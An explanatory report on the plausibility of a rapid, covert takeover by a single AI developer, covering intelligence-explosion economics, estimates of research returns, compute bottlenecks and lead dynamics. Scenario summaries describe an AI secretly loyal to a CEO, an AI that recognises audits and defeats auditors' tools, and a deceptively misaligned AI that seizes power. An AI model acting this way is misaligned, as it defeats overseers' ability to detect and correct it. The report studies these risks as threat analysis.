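# Rapid, covert takeover by a single AI developer: how plausible it is and what checks exist

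## What would a rapid, covert takeover by one AI developer involve?

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some researchers fear that one of them could build a system far more capable than anything its rivals or any government has, keep it to itself, and use it to take control of a country, or even the world, before outsiders understood what was happening. Either the company's leaders or the AI system itself might end up in charge. This has not happened. The fear is mostly about AI that surpasses top human experts at strategic planning, hacking and weapons development. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) focuses on AI at this level. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies very fast AI progress.

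*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario from AI Futures Project, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that has hundreds of thousands of copies of a superhuman coding model at work by July 2027. Its chief executive expects the government to take notice soon and push him aside. He has private access to a version of the model that runs without logging and refuses no requests, and in August he orders it to retrain the company's other AIs to secretly serve him. To get the access this requires, he tells a few compliant employees that he is investigating insider threats. Later that year the president creates an oversight committee and strips the chief executive of his special privileges. This does not weaken his control, because the AI that the committee oversees, and increasingly listens to, already serves him.

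A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in the world, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Takeover means gaining control over a state or the world that its institutions can no longer check or reverse. A company that grows enormously rich or wins every government contract has great influence, but it has not taken over if a court or legislature could still break it up.

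"Rapid" means months rather than years. OpenBrain's chief executive needs about two months to reach a nearly unassailable position. His open dominance comes much later, but the period that matters is the one in which resistance could still work. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a slower takeover. In it, a fictional firm called Apex AI makes its breakthrough in 2029 and gains more control over the American state during the next six years, largely through a council that the government set up. Many of the mechanisms are the same, but voters, courts and rivals have years to notice.

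A takeover is covert if outsiders do not understand what is happening until it is too late to resist, though they may well be suspicious before then. In the OpenBrain scenario, the company's rivals distrust its chief executive and win the right to audit his AI, but the AI recognises the tests and defeats the auditors' tools, and officials attribute the remaining doubts to envy.

A takeover could target one country or the whole world. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) suggests that the best strategy for someone who wanted to take over the world might be to seize the United States first, or whichever country led in superhuman AI, and then use it to take over the rest.

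### Leader-led and AI-led takeover

A takeover could be leader-led, with people at the developer using AI that obeys them, or AI-led, with an AI system built by the developer pursuing its own goals. Davidson and colleagues describe both as three-step stories that begin when humanity develops superhuman AI and end when that AI seizes power. The stories differ only in the middle step, where the AI is either under the control of a small group or "misaligned", meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend.

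That middle step is the hardest one to observe. AI Futures Project concedes that the two versions "look basically identical from the outside". In either case the AI passes its tests, accumulates access, and appears to do what the chief executive wants. The difference lies in goals stored somewhere in the model's parameters, which nobody, including the chief executive, can yet identify with confidence. The OpenBrain story assumes both that developers can reliably give an AI the goals they choose and that nobody can reliably check which goals an AI has. AI Futures Project acknowledges that these assumptions are in tension, and adds that a plotter would have to be unreasonably confident that the AI was loyal. According to Forethought, a coup by people using a deceptively misaligned AI might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

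An unexplained gap in a company's logs is alarming to outsiders whether it points to a takeover led by an AI or by a person, and many of the same checks apply to both. One exception is that better methods for making AI obey would reduce the danger of an AI-led takeover but give a would-be dictator a more dependable tool. Conversely, AI Futures Project thinks a chief executive's takeover is less likely if alignment proves so hard that only a government-coordinated slowdown can solve it, because officials would then be looking closely at what happened inside the company.

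### Where the worry came from

The oldest part of the argument is about speed. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits with starting this line of thought. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Humanity would need to invent nothing further, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Good's argument treats humanity as a whole and leaves open what would happen if only one group of people had the machine.

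In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the leading AI project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether it does depends on how its head start compares with the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins, but if it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time and none will be far enough ahead.

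Bostrom works through an intermediate case in which the leader gains an enormous lead in ability even though its climb overlaps with its nearest rival's. Suppose the climb takes a year and the leader starts six months before the rival. Suppose also that it takes nine months to reach the point where the AI itself contributes most of the work of improving it, and only three more to finish. When the leader finishes, the rival is six months into its own climb and still three months short of the point where its progress would take off. Six-month leads are not unusual. In six Cold War weapons and space races that Bostrom examined, the gap between the first and second country ranged from about one month to about sixty.

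AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* sets out and then answers a common objection that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and that no single project is likely to out-invent the rest of the world combined. On this view, progress should look more like the Industrial Revolution, with ideas spreading by trade and theft and coalitions forming against the leader. Bostrom's arithmetic is a partial reply because it requires the leader to reach the steep part of the curve first, not to out-invent the world for decades, though it assumes that the curve has a steep part.

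By 2017, people trying to build such systems had begun to fear one another. OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a new for-profit company, and by OpenAI's account Elon Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive. On 20 September, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman sent Musk and Sam Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which OpenAI (2024) later published in full. They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or exceed people across most kinds of intellectual work. Musk was afraid that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, but thought it a bad reason to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead. They also rejected Musk's assurance that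 their freedom to quit was their greatest power, because once a company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it. They asked whether AGI was truly Altman's main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes after they sent the email.

The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, partly in court documents and partly because OpenAI released them to defend itself, which is a reason to read them with some care. In an email a week before the break, Musk wrote that "initial control" would "change quickly" and sketched a sixteen-person board on which he would have about a quarter of the influence. The court never settled who had sought how much control. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*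 (2026) reported. Altman testified at the trial that the founders had not thought AGI could be under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". The episode shows that the people closest to the technology took the possibility of a takeover seriously enough, nine years ago, to risk losing their main funder over it, though it doesn't make a takeover likely.

### From training to release

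Whether a developer could keep its lead secret depends on how a model gets from a data centre to the public. The company first trains a neural network on an immense quantity of text and other data, using many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network predicts the data well. A further stage, post-training, turns this predictor into a usable product. Engineers reward the model for good answers and completed tasks, and train it to decline dangerous requests. They can also keep a "helpful-only" version without the training to decline, which is useful for research. OpenBrain's chief executive plots with a model of this kind.

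The company's staff, and sometimes invited outsiders, then test the model. Employees may already be using it to write code and run experiments. This internal deployment can start before testing ends and continue indefinitely without a release, and 80,000 Hours notes that companies already deploy some models that they have not released to the public. Companies usually release a model through an app or a programming interface, which lets customers send requests while the parameters stay on the company's servers. Outsiders can download the parameters and run the system independently only if the model is open-weight.

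Most outsiders therefore first see a model directly when it is released. Until then, a company can keep secret whether a better model exists, how good it is and what staff are doing with it. In November 2015, Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI published. Such a rule would not apply to a model that the company never released.

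Releasing a model does not reveal everything it can do, either. James Tillman, in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), points out that some recent models keep improving when they get far more computing power per task than they had in training. An early reasoning model trained to use at most 100,000 tokens, or small chunks of text, per problem gained nothing from a larger allowance, but a newer one might do better with a million tokens, or a billion. Tillman calls the distinction "mostly invisible to lab outsiders", who do not know how much computing power each training task used, and expects it to make tests for dangerous abilities much harder. A developer could sell a model to everyone and still be the only one able to afford the computing power needed to use its full abilities.

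### The five conditions

A takeover that is both rapid and covert needs five things to be true at once.

1. **AI progress becomes very fast.** At an ordinary pace, rivals catch up and governments have time to learn what they are dealing with.
2. **One developer gets far ahead.** If several companies have similar models, each can help to check the others.
3. **The lead stays hidden.** Outsiders either do not know how capable the best internal model is or do not know what it is doing.
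4. **The lead can be turned into power.** A brilliant model in a data centre does not command an army or collect taxes. Something has to connect the two, whether hacking, new weapons, political persuasion or AI with secret loyalties inside the state.
5. **Nobody with the means to stop it does so.** That includes employees, suppliers and, above all, the state in which the company operates. nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, regards a company's need to get past its own government as the main reason why company leaders are not the likeliest people to seize control.

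A check needs to defeat only one of these to stop the takeover. An engineer who goes to a newspaper ends the concealment, even if the company is years ahead. A military that doesn't use the company's AI in its weapons removes one way to take power, even if it knows nothing of the company's secrets.

Multiplying the probabilities of the five conditions would probably understate the chance that all of them hold, because there are good reasons to think that fast progress makes several of the others easier to meet. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an even chance of holding. If they were independent, all five would hold about 3 times in 100. If the last four always followed from the first, all five would hold 50 times in 100. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between. The leading developers have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. *Could a company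 overpower nations?* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same few months become a much larger gap in ability. The leader might then keep its best system internal and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military, or sell it to a government that had no other adequate defence. Secrecy also gets easier because, as Bostrom noted, an AI system doing the work of a large staff would have no disgruntled employees for rivals to poach or bribe.

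Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. OpenBrain's chief executive acts when he does because the speed of progress has finally alarmed the White House, and a slower company would have attracted less attention. 80,000 Hours also allows that an intelligence explosion might fizzle early and let the laggards catch up. And a measure that weakens one condition can make another part of the problem worse. Keeping several companies level would deny any of them a commanding lead, but Cotra warns that a tighter race leaves each of them less slack for work on alignment and control, which raises the risk that the AI takes over by itself.

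## Can automated research make AI progress suddenly much faster?

AI companies improve their models by using more chips and by improving their software, which includes the training methods, the training data and the code that runs the finished model. Researchers improve the software by thinking of a change, writing the code, testing it and keeping it if it works. If AI could do all of this, better models would do better research, which would produce better models. If AI progress accelerated in this way, without needing more chips, it would be a software intelligence explosion. AI could also help design chips, but that loop is slow because factories take years to build. A company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

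Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and runs as many copies as it can of a model that can do everything its researchers do. The copies might find a way to run the model with half the computation, which would let the company run twice as many, or a better training method, which would make the next copies more skilled. The larger or more skilled workforce then looks for further improvements, but each one takes more work to find than the last because the easy ones are gone. Progress speeds up if the workforce's capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

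Fully automating AI research might not cause the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good wrote would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In the models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), even a company that had fully automated its research would see progress fade if good ideas became hard to find too quickly, or if it ran short of something that AI could not supply.

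The automated workforce would start out very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. That would amount to 20 million working days of research every day, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. Even 20 million automated researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because they would duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

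### A simple model

Economists use a number called r, the returns to research effort, to summarise how growth in the research workforce compares with the rising difficulty of research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as efficient.

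From this definition it is possible to work out how long each doubling of efficiency takes when AI does the research and the amount of compute stays fixed:

1. To double efficiency, the company must multiply its cumulative research by 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling requires the same multiplication from a larger base, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one.
3. The workforce is now twice as large, because the same chips run twice as many copies, so it gets through a given amount of research in half the time.
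4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is 1, this factor is 1 and progress continues at a steady pace. If r is 2, the factor is 0.71 and each doubling is quicker than the one before. If r is 0.7, the factor is 1.35 and progress slows, even though AI does all the research. The table shows the last two cases, starting with a doubling that takes six months.

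| Software efficiency | Months for this doubling, r = 2 | Months since start, r = 2 | Months for this doubling, r = 0.7 | Months since start, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 times | 4.2 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 times | 3.0 | 13.2 | 10.9 | 24.9 |
| 16 times | 2.1 | 15.4 | 14.6 | 39.6 |
| 32 times | 1.5 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 59.3 |
| 64 times | 1.1 | 17.9 | 26.5 | 85.8 |

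When r is 2, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 20 months. Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so r must fall below 1 at some point as software approaches physical limits. But unless something else slows progress, most of the improvement comes in the last few months before that happens. When r is 0.7, the same 64-fold gain takes more than seven years.

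An r above 1 does not guarantee a sudden acceleration, though. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the runaway point is four and a half years away instead of 20 months. That would be an extraordinary acceleration by historical standards, but rivals and governments would have much longer to react.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from historical data that the feedback could well overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, then produced central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90% ranges are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill think the data behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise.

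Chan and colleagues start from the averages of these estimates and today's pace, at which better software alone doubles training efficiency about every four and a half months. They calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at the present rate would take about five weeks. Their equation rather generously assumes that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by 2.6, although large research teams usually get less out of each extra person. With the same r but proportional returns, as in the simple model above, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which would still be rapid.

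The historical data could mislead more seriously because AI companies were using much more compute every year while their software improved, and some of the improvements worked only because of it. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gives large gains at high compute and relatively small ones at low compute. An estimate that credits researchers with all of the improvement will be too high for a company whose stock of chips is fixed. Other errors bias estimates downward. Most estimates leave out post-training, where much recent progress has happened, and count researchers without allowing for the possibility that a few brilliant ones are worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in a field, which could bias the result in either direction. Economists have tested equations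 of this type on industries growing by a few percent a year, not on anything like an intelligence explosion.

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated how big an explosion would be if AI fully automated the research. They combined guesses about the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of software, and r. They put the probability that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60%, and the probability that it would compress more than ten at about 20%. A year of progress here means all the progress of a recent year, including what came from additional chips. Their weakest input is the distance to the limits, which they estimated largely by interviewing people about how far software might one day surpass the efficiency of the human brain. Davidson has accepted that a much wider range would be reasonable, which would make very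 large explosions more likely. The percentages are informed judgments, conditional on full automation.

### Experiments need compute

The main objection to the simple model is that researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a company has a million times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers may have nothing to do but wait for results.

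Whether this is a serious obstacle depends on how well research labour can replace compute. More careful researchers might choose better experiments and need fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their budgets between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so a company that could easily substitute one for the other should have bought much more compute per employee.

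Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress however much labour there is. When they treated all compute as alike, they got 2.58, which means that labour substitutes well for compute. They then tried a model in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Such experiments became more expensive over the decade because the largest models grew so much. With this model, the estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

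The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on which experiments matter. If labour can replace compute, an explosion requires roughly the same conditions as in the simple model. If it cannot, each improvement must make the next so much easier that even a human research team of constant size could have started an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, and nothing in the history of the field suggests it.

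The data are too weak to choose between them. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. That would make research compute nine times training compute rather than a third of it, though the two estimates may define research differently. If the assumed ratio was wrong but the true ratio was constant, the result would be little affected. But Whitfill and Wu say the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over the decade.

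People who expect an explosion reply that AI researchers would learn to do without large experiments. If results at a thousandth of full scale reliably carried over, a company could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-scale test. More efficient training does not solve the problem by itself, because it also increases the effective size of the company's best models, and experiments have to grow to match. Learning more from each experiment would help.

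AI might speed up research by wasting fewer experiments. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and might get better at it. But they may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models, and Chan and colleagues think nobody has enough data to settle the question.

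### Other things that could run short

Data is another possible limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, retrained small models with the publicly known methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, mixing old methods with new data and vice versa. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. They used little compute and fairly easy tests, so the ratio may differ for the largest models. Still, the result suggests that automated researchers would have to be good at producing data as well as at inventing algorithms. Models can generate their own data in mathematics and programming by attempting problems and checking the answers, but in biology new data has to come from experiments.

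Some steps also take a long time whether people or AI systems do them. The largest training runs can last three months or more. In the table above, when r is 2, the fourth doubling takes about two months, so the software would be improving faster than the company could use it to train a new model. The company could partly work around this by repeatedly improving a model it had already trained, but nobody has good evidence on how far that can go.

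Tasks that AI cannot do could also limit the speedup. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software that the simple model treats as one. Greater efficiency lets a company run more copies of a model, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. If every task is necessary, running a million more copies of a model that can't do one of them helps little. The analysis leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it does not settle the argument about compute.

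Even a real acceleration could be short. Suppose running a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute use to zero, the model will only be twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short acceleration a "growth spurt". They think one is likely, because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of the training process than others. Their example is kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips. If kernels already achieve 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double their efficiency.

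### How much research does AI do now?

At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and to above 90% in September, according to an October securities filing. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But in a survey that Anthropic published alongside one of its models in April, staff estimated that their own productivity had risen only about fourfold. Even that probably overstates how much the research sped up, because engineers can write a lot of code without learning anything new about how to train models.

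Anthropic has also tried to estimate how much of its research and development AI leads, meaning that AI completes the work with only high-level human supervision. The estimate was 26% in August 2026, up from about 1% roughly half a year earlier. Anthropic's own models provided the underlying ratings, so the estimate depends on how well they judge what counts as leading. It measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. The share's rapid growth is more striking than its current level, since another rise of that size would leave AI leading about half of the work.

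Companies also test their models directly on research tasks, with mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on recent models and found that the models generally beat people at optimisation problems when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but usually failed at complex debugging problems. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. An optimisation problem comes with a score, so a model can try one change after another and keep whatever raises it, whereas debugging requires working out what went wrong first. Neither kind of test measures how much models speed up a company's research, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that benchmark questions differ from the problems that come up in training a real model.

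METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. That length used to double about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that, if this continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do tasks that take an expert several months. METR uses only tasks with clear measures of success, which much research lacks.

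In a few cases, AI has carried out a whole research project. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. In another case, AI systems working on their own found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did.

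In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions that researchers had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both sets of results. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most evaluations exaggerate how close automation is, because they use narrow tasks with easily verified results.

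These findings are compatible with the good results on optimisation problems, because a model might be very good at refining known methods and still be bad at coming up with new ones. The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much progress comes from each. Small improvements to known methods could add up to a lot over the years, and today's models may be nearly ready to make them. But if most progress comes from a few unusual ideas, the loop is missing an essential part. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has listed more than sixty tasks involved in AI research and rated how far AI automates each one. This is a sensible way to look for the missing parts, but the ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments.

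### Has progress already sped up?

If automated research were making a large difference, the models should be improving faster. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data that seem to show that they are. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and the loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts text it has not seen. (Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale.) Pachocki thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage and that later training mainly harnesses it.

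In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, would have predicted a slowdown. The steeper line covers less than a year, so its exact slope is unreliable, but the change is too large to dismiss.

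The timing fits both the spread of AI agents through OpenAI's research and a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pretraining for about two years. When it succeeded in about March, with a model code-named Spud, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model as the product of two years of research. On this account, people did most of the work, and the improvements reached the models all at once. gw treats this as the default hypothesis. The next few models should help distinguish it from a strong feedback loop, which would keep loss falling fast or make it fall even faster. If gw's explanation is right, loss will go back to falling more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog of improvements.

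General measures of ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, show no comparable break. In a research note on 5 December, METR offered the hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use a larger number of output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

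Loss also does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that follows pretraining. Kaplan (2026) noted this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Those effects can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. So a company could make much better models while its loss barely changed, and a rapid fall in loss might not make its models much more useful straight away.

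An earlier acceleration is a reason to be careful about crediting this one to automated research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability began to rise faster when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, based on programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change. Agents were not yet good enough to have caused that speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) adds that it was really an acceleration at OpenAI, where the pace roughly doubled in 2024. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. The Anthropic speed-up may just be the same improvement in training arriving there a year later, though many people credit AI coding agents. If AI research assistance were the main cause, one would expect OpenAI to have sped up again too.

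### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback must be for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Historically, research effort and the efficiency of training software have both grown about threefold a year, so they assume that 15% more research effort eventually makes software about 15% more efficient. Experience with scaling suggests that this efficiency gain raises a model's score by about one point. The feedback therefore sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, which is enough to produce the next point.

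They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since companies began to use coding agents. At that rate, an extra point leads to about 0.6 of a point more, which in turn leads to less than 0.4 of a point, and the effect fades. On this estimate, AI is already speeding up its own development, but progress will accelerate only if the company keeps adding people and chips.

The 9% comes mostly from engineers' reports of their own productivity, which people are not very good at judging. The 15% is also uncertain. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown much more than threefold a year as a result, each unit of it has produced less progress than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the threshold is higher than 15%. But Cunningham and colleagues also see ample evidence that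 the gain in productivity from each point has been rising. The 9% estimate dates from September and would have to rise by only about two thirds to reach 15%. Pachocki, who has seen OpenAI's unreleased models, thinks a burst of advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

Such a burst might not make AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that most other work requires. The narrow abilities could improve much faster because a computer can quickly check whether a proof is correct or a program runs faster, while checking whether a political strategy works takes months and involves other people. Hacking could probably also improve very fast, since an attempt to break into a test system succeeds or fails within hours, but the ability to persuade officials or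 command an army's loyalty probably could not.

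## Would one developer pull far ahead of its rivals?

The leading companies are a few months apart, and Cotra calls ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable". At the present pace, a company three months behind its rival has a slightly worse model, but the same delay would leave it further behind if AI research became much faster.

### How a lead in months becomes a lead in ability

If a rival follows the same path as the leader, L months behind, the gap between them is the progress the leader made in the last L months, which is roughly its speed times L. A 3-month lead is therefore worth 3 months of today's progress if the leader moves at today's speed, and 30 months of it if the leader moves ten times as fast.

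By METR's measurements, the length of the tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every three months. At that rate, 30 months of progress would be ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase. If the leader's AI could finish a project that takes an expert a working year of 2,000 hours, its rival's AI could manage tasks that take an expert about two hours. This assumes that the trend continues far beyond the range METR has measured.

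A gap of that size takes time to open and depends on when the rival speeds up. In the table below, the leader starts three months ahead and its research suddenly becomes ten times as fast. The figures show its lead in ability, measured in months of progress at today's pace.

| Months since the leader sped up | Rival speeds up 3 months later | Both speed up together | Rival speeds up 3 months later, but each surge lasts only 2 months |
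|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 21 | 3 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 30 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 30 | 3 | 3 |

If a rival has to reach the leader's old level before it can speed up, the gap grows to 30 months of progress at today's pace. The rival then moves as fast as the leader and stays three calendar months behind. If both companies speed up at the same moment, perhaps because both use a published method, the gap stays at three months of progress at today's pace, which the rival can now make in nine days.

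If the surge ends early, the leader is ahead by a year or more for about three months, until the rival goes through the same surge and catches up. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use those months to do something that the rival's later progress could not undo.

These examples assume that both companies eventually reach the same speed, but a rival with fewer chips might not. If its research became only five times as fast, the gap would keep growing after the third month and reach 45 months by the sixth.

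The gap would also keep growing if progress kept accelerating. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a Forethought paper, compares several kinds of accelerating growth. Let A measure an AI's ability, such as how much research it can do. If A grows exponentially, the ratio of the leader's A to its rival's stays constant. If A's growth rate is proportional to A², A heads towards infinity at some finite time T. At time t, the leader's AI is then (T − t + L) ÷ (T − t) times as capable as that of a rival L months behind. With a 3-month lead, it is 1.25 times as capable 12 months before T, 2 times as capable 3 months before, and 4 times as capable 1 month before. Real progress would have to depart from this curve before T, but a leader that got far along it could gain an enormous advantage.

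The Forethought paper argues that such growth is harder to get than many economic models imply. It requires the generation time (how long an AI takes to produce an improved successor) to shrink towards zero. A three-month lead is 13 generations if each takes a week, but only one if each takes three months, which is about how long the largest training runs last. The leader might therefore gain much less than the simple formula predicts, unless it could substantially improve its models between training runs.

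### Can one project outrun everyone else?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one developer would pull far ahead of its rivals, in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself extremely quickly. Yudkowsky expected this to happen in one place, on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). He also wrote that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years.

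Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on a few deep insights about architecture, so a small team might find them. He also expected AIs with different designs to have great difficulty sharing what they had learned, because each would represent a concept, such as an apple, in its own way. On this view, the leading developer would need little from its rivals' work, and its own progress would do little to help them catch up.

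Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to build better ones until it can suddenly dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

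He also objected to the amount of growth involved. He estimated that an AI would need about sixty doublings in capability to go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world, and Yudkowsky seemed to be suggesting that this could happen in a week. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might take some years to reach the critical point, with a smaller but still very large jump after that.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on many of the factors that would decide how far ahead the winner got. The lead would tend to be larger if success depended on a few crucial design choices or if early wins made later ones easier, and smaller if information leaked, developers shared standards or companies bought from one another. Hanson thought the transitions to farming and industry had produced less dominant winners than earlier transitions, such as the origin of life, mainly because information had come to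 leak much more easily.

AI has since developed in a way neither quite expected. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and modern training looks a lot like that. But the data includes much of what people have written, which fits Hanson's claim that an AI would need to inherit much of humanity's accumulated knowledge. Companies also use similar architectures, so they can copy one another's methods more easily than Yudkowsky predicted. Patel and Han's finding that better data has improved training more than better designs have also fits Hanson's picture of many small contributions.

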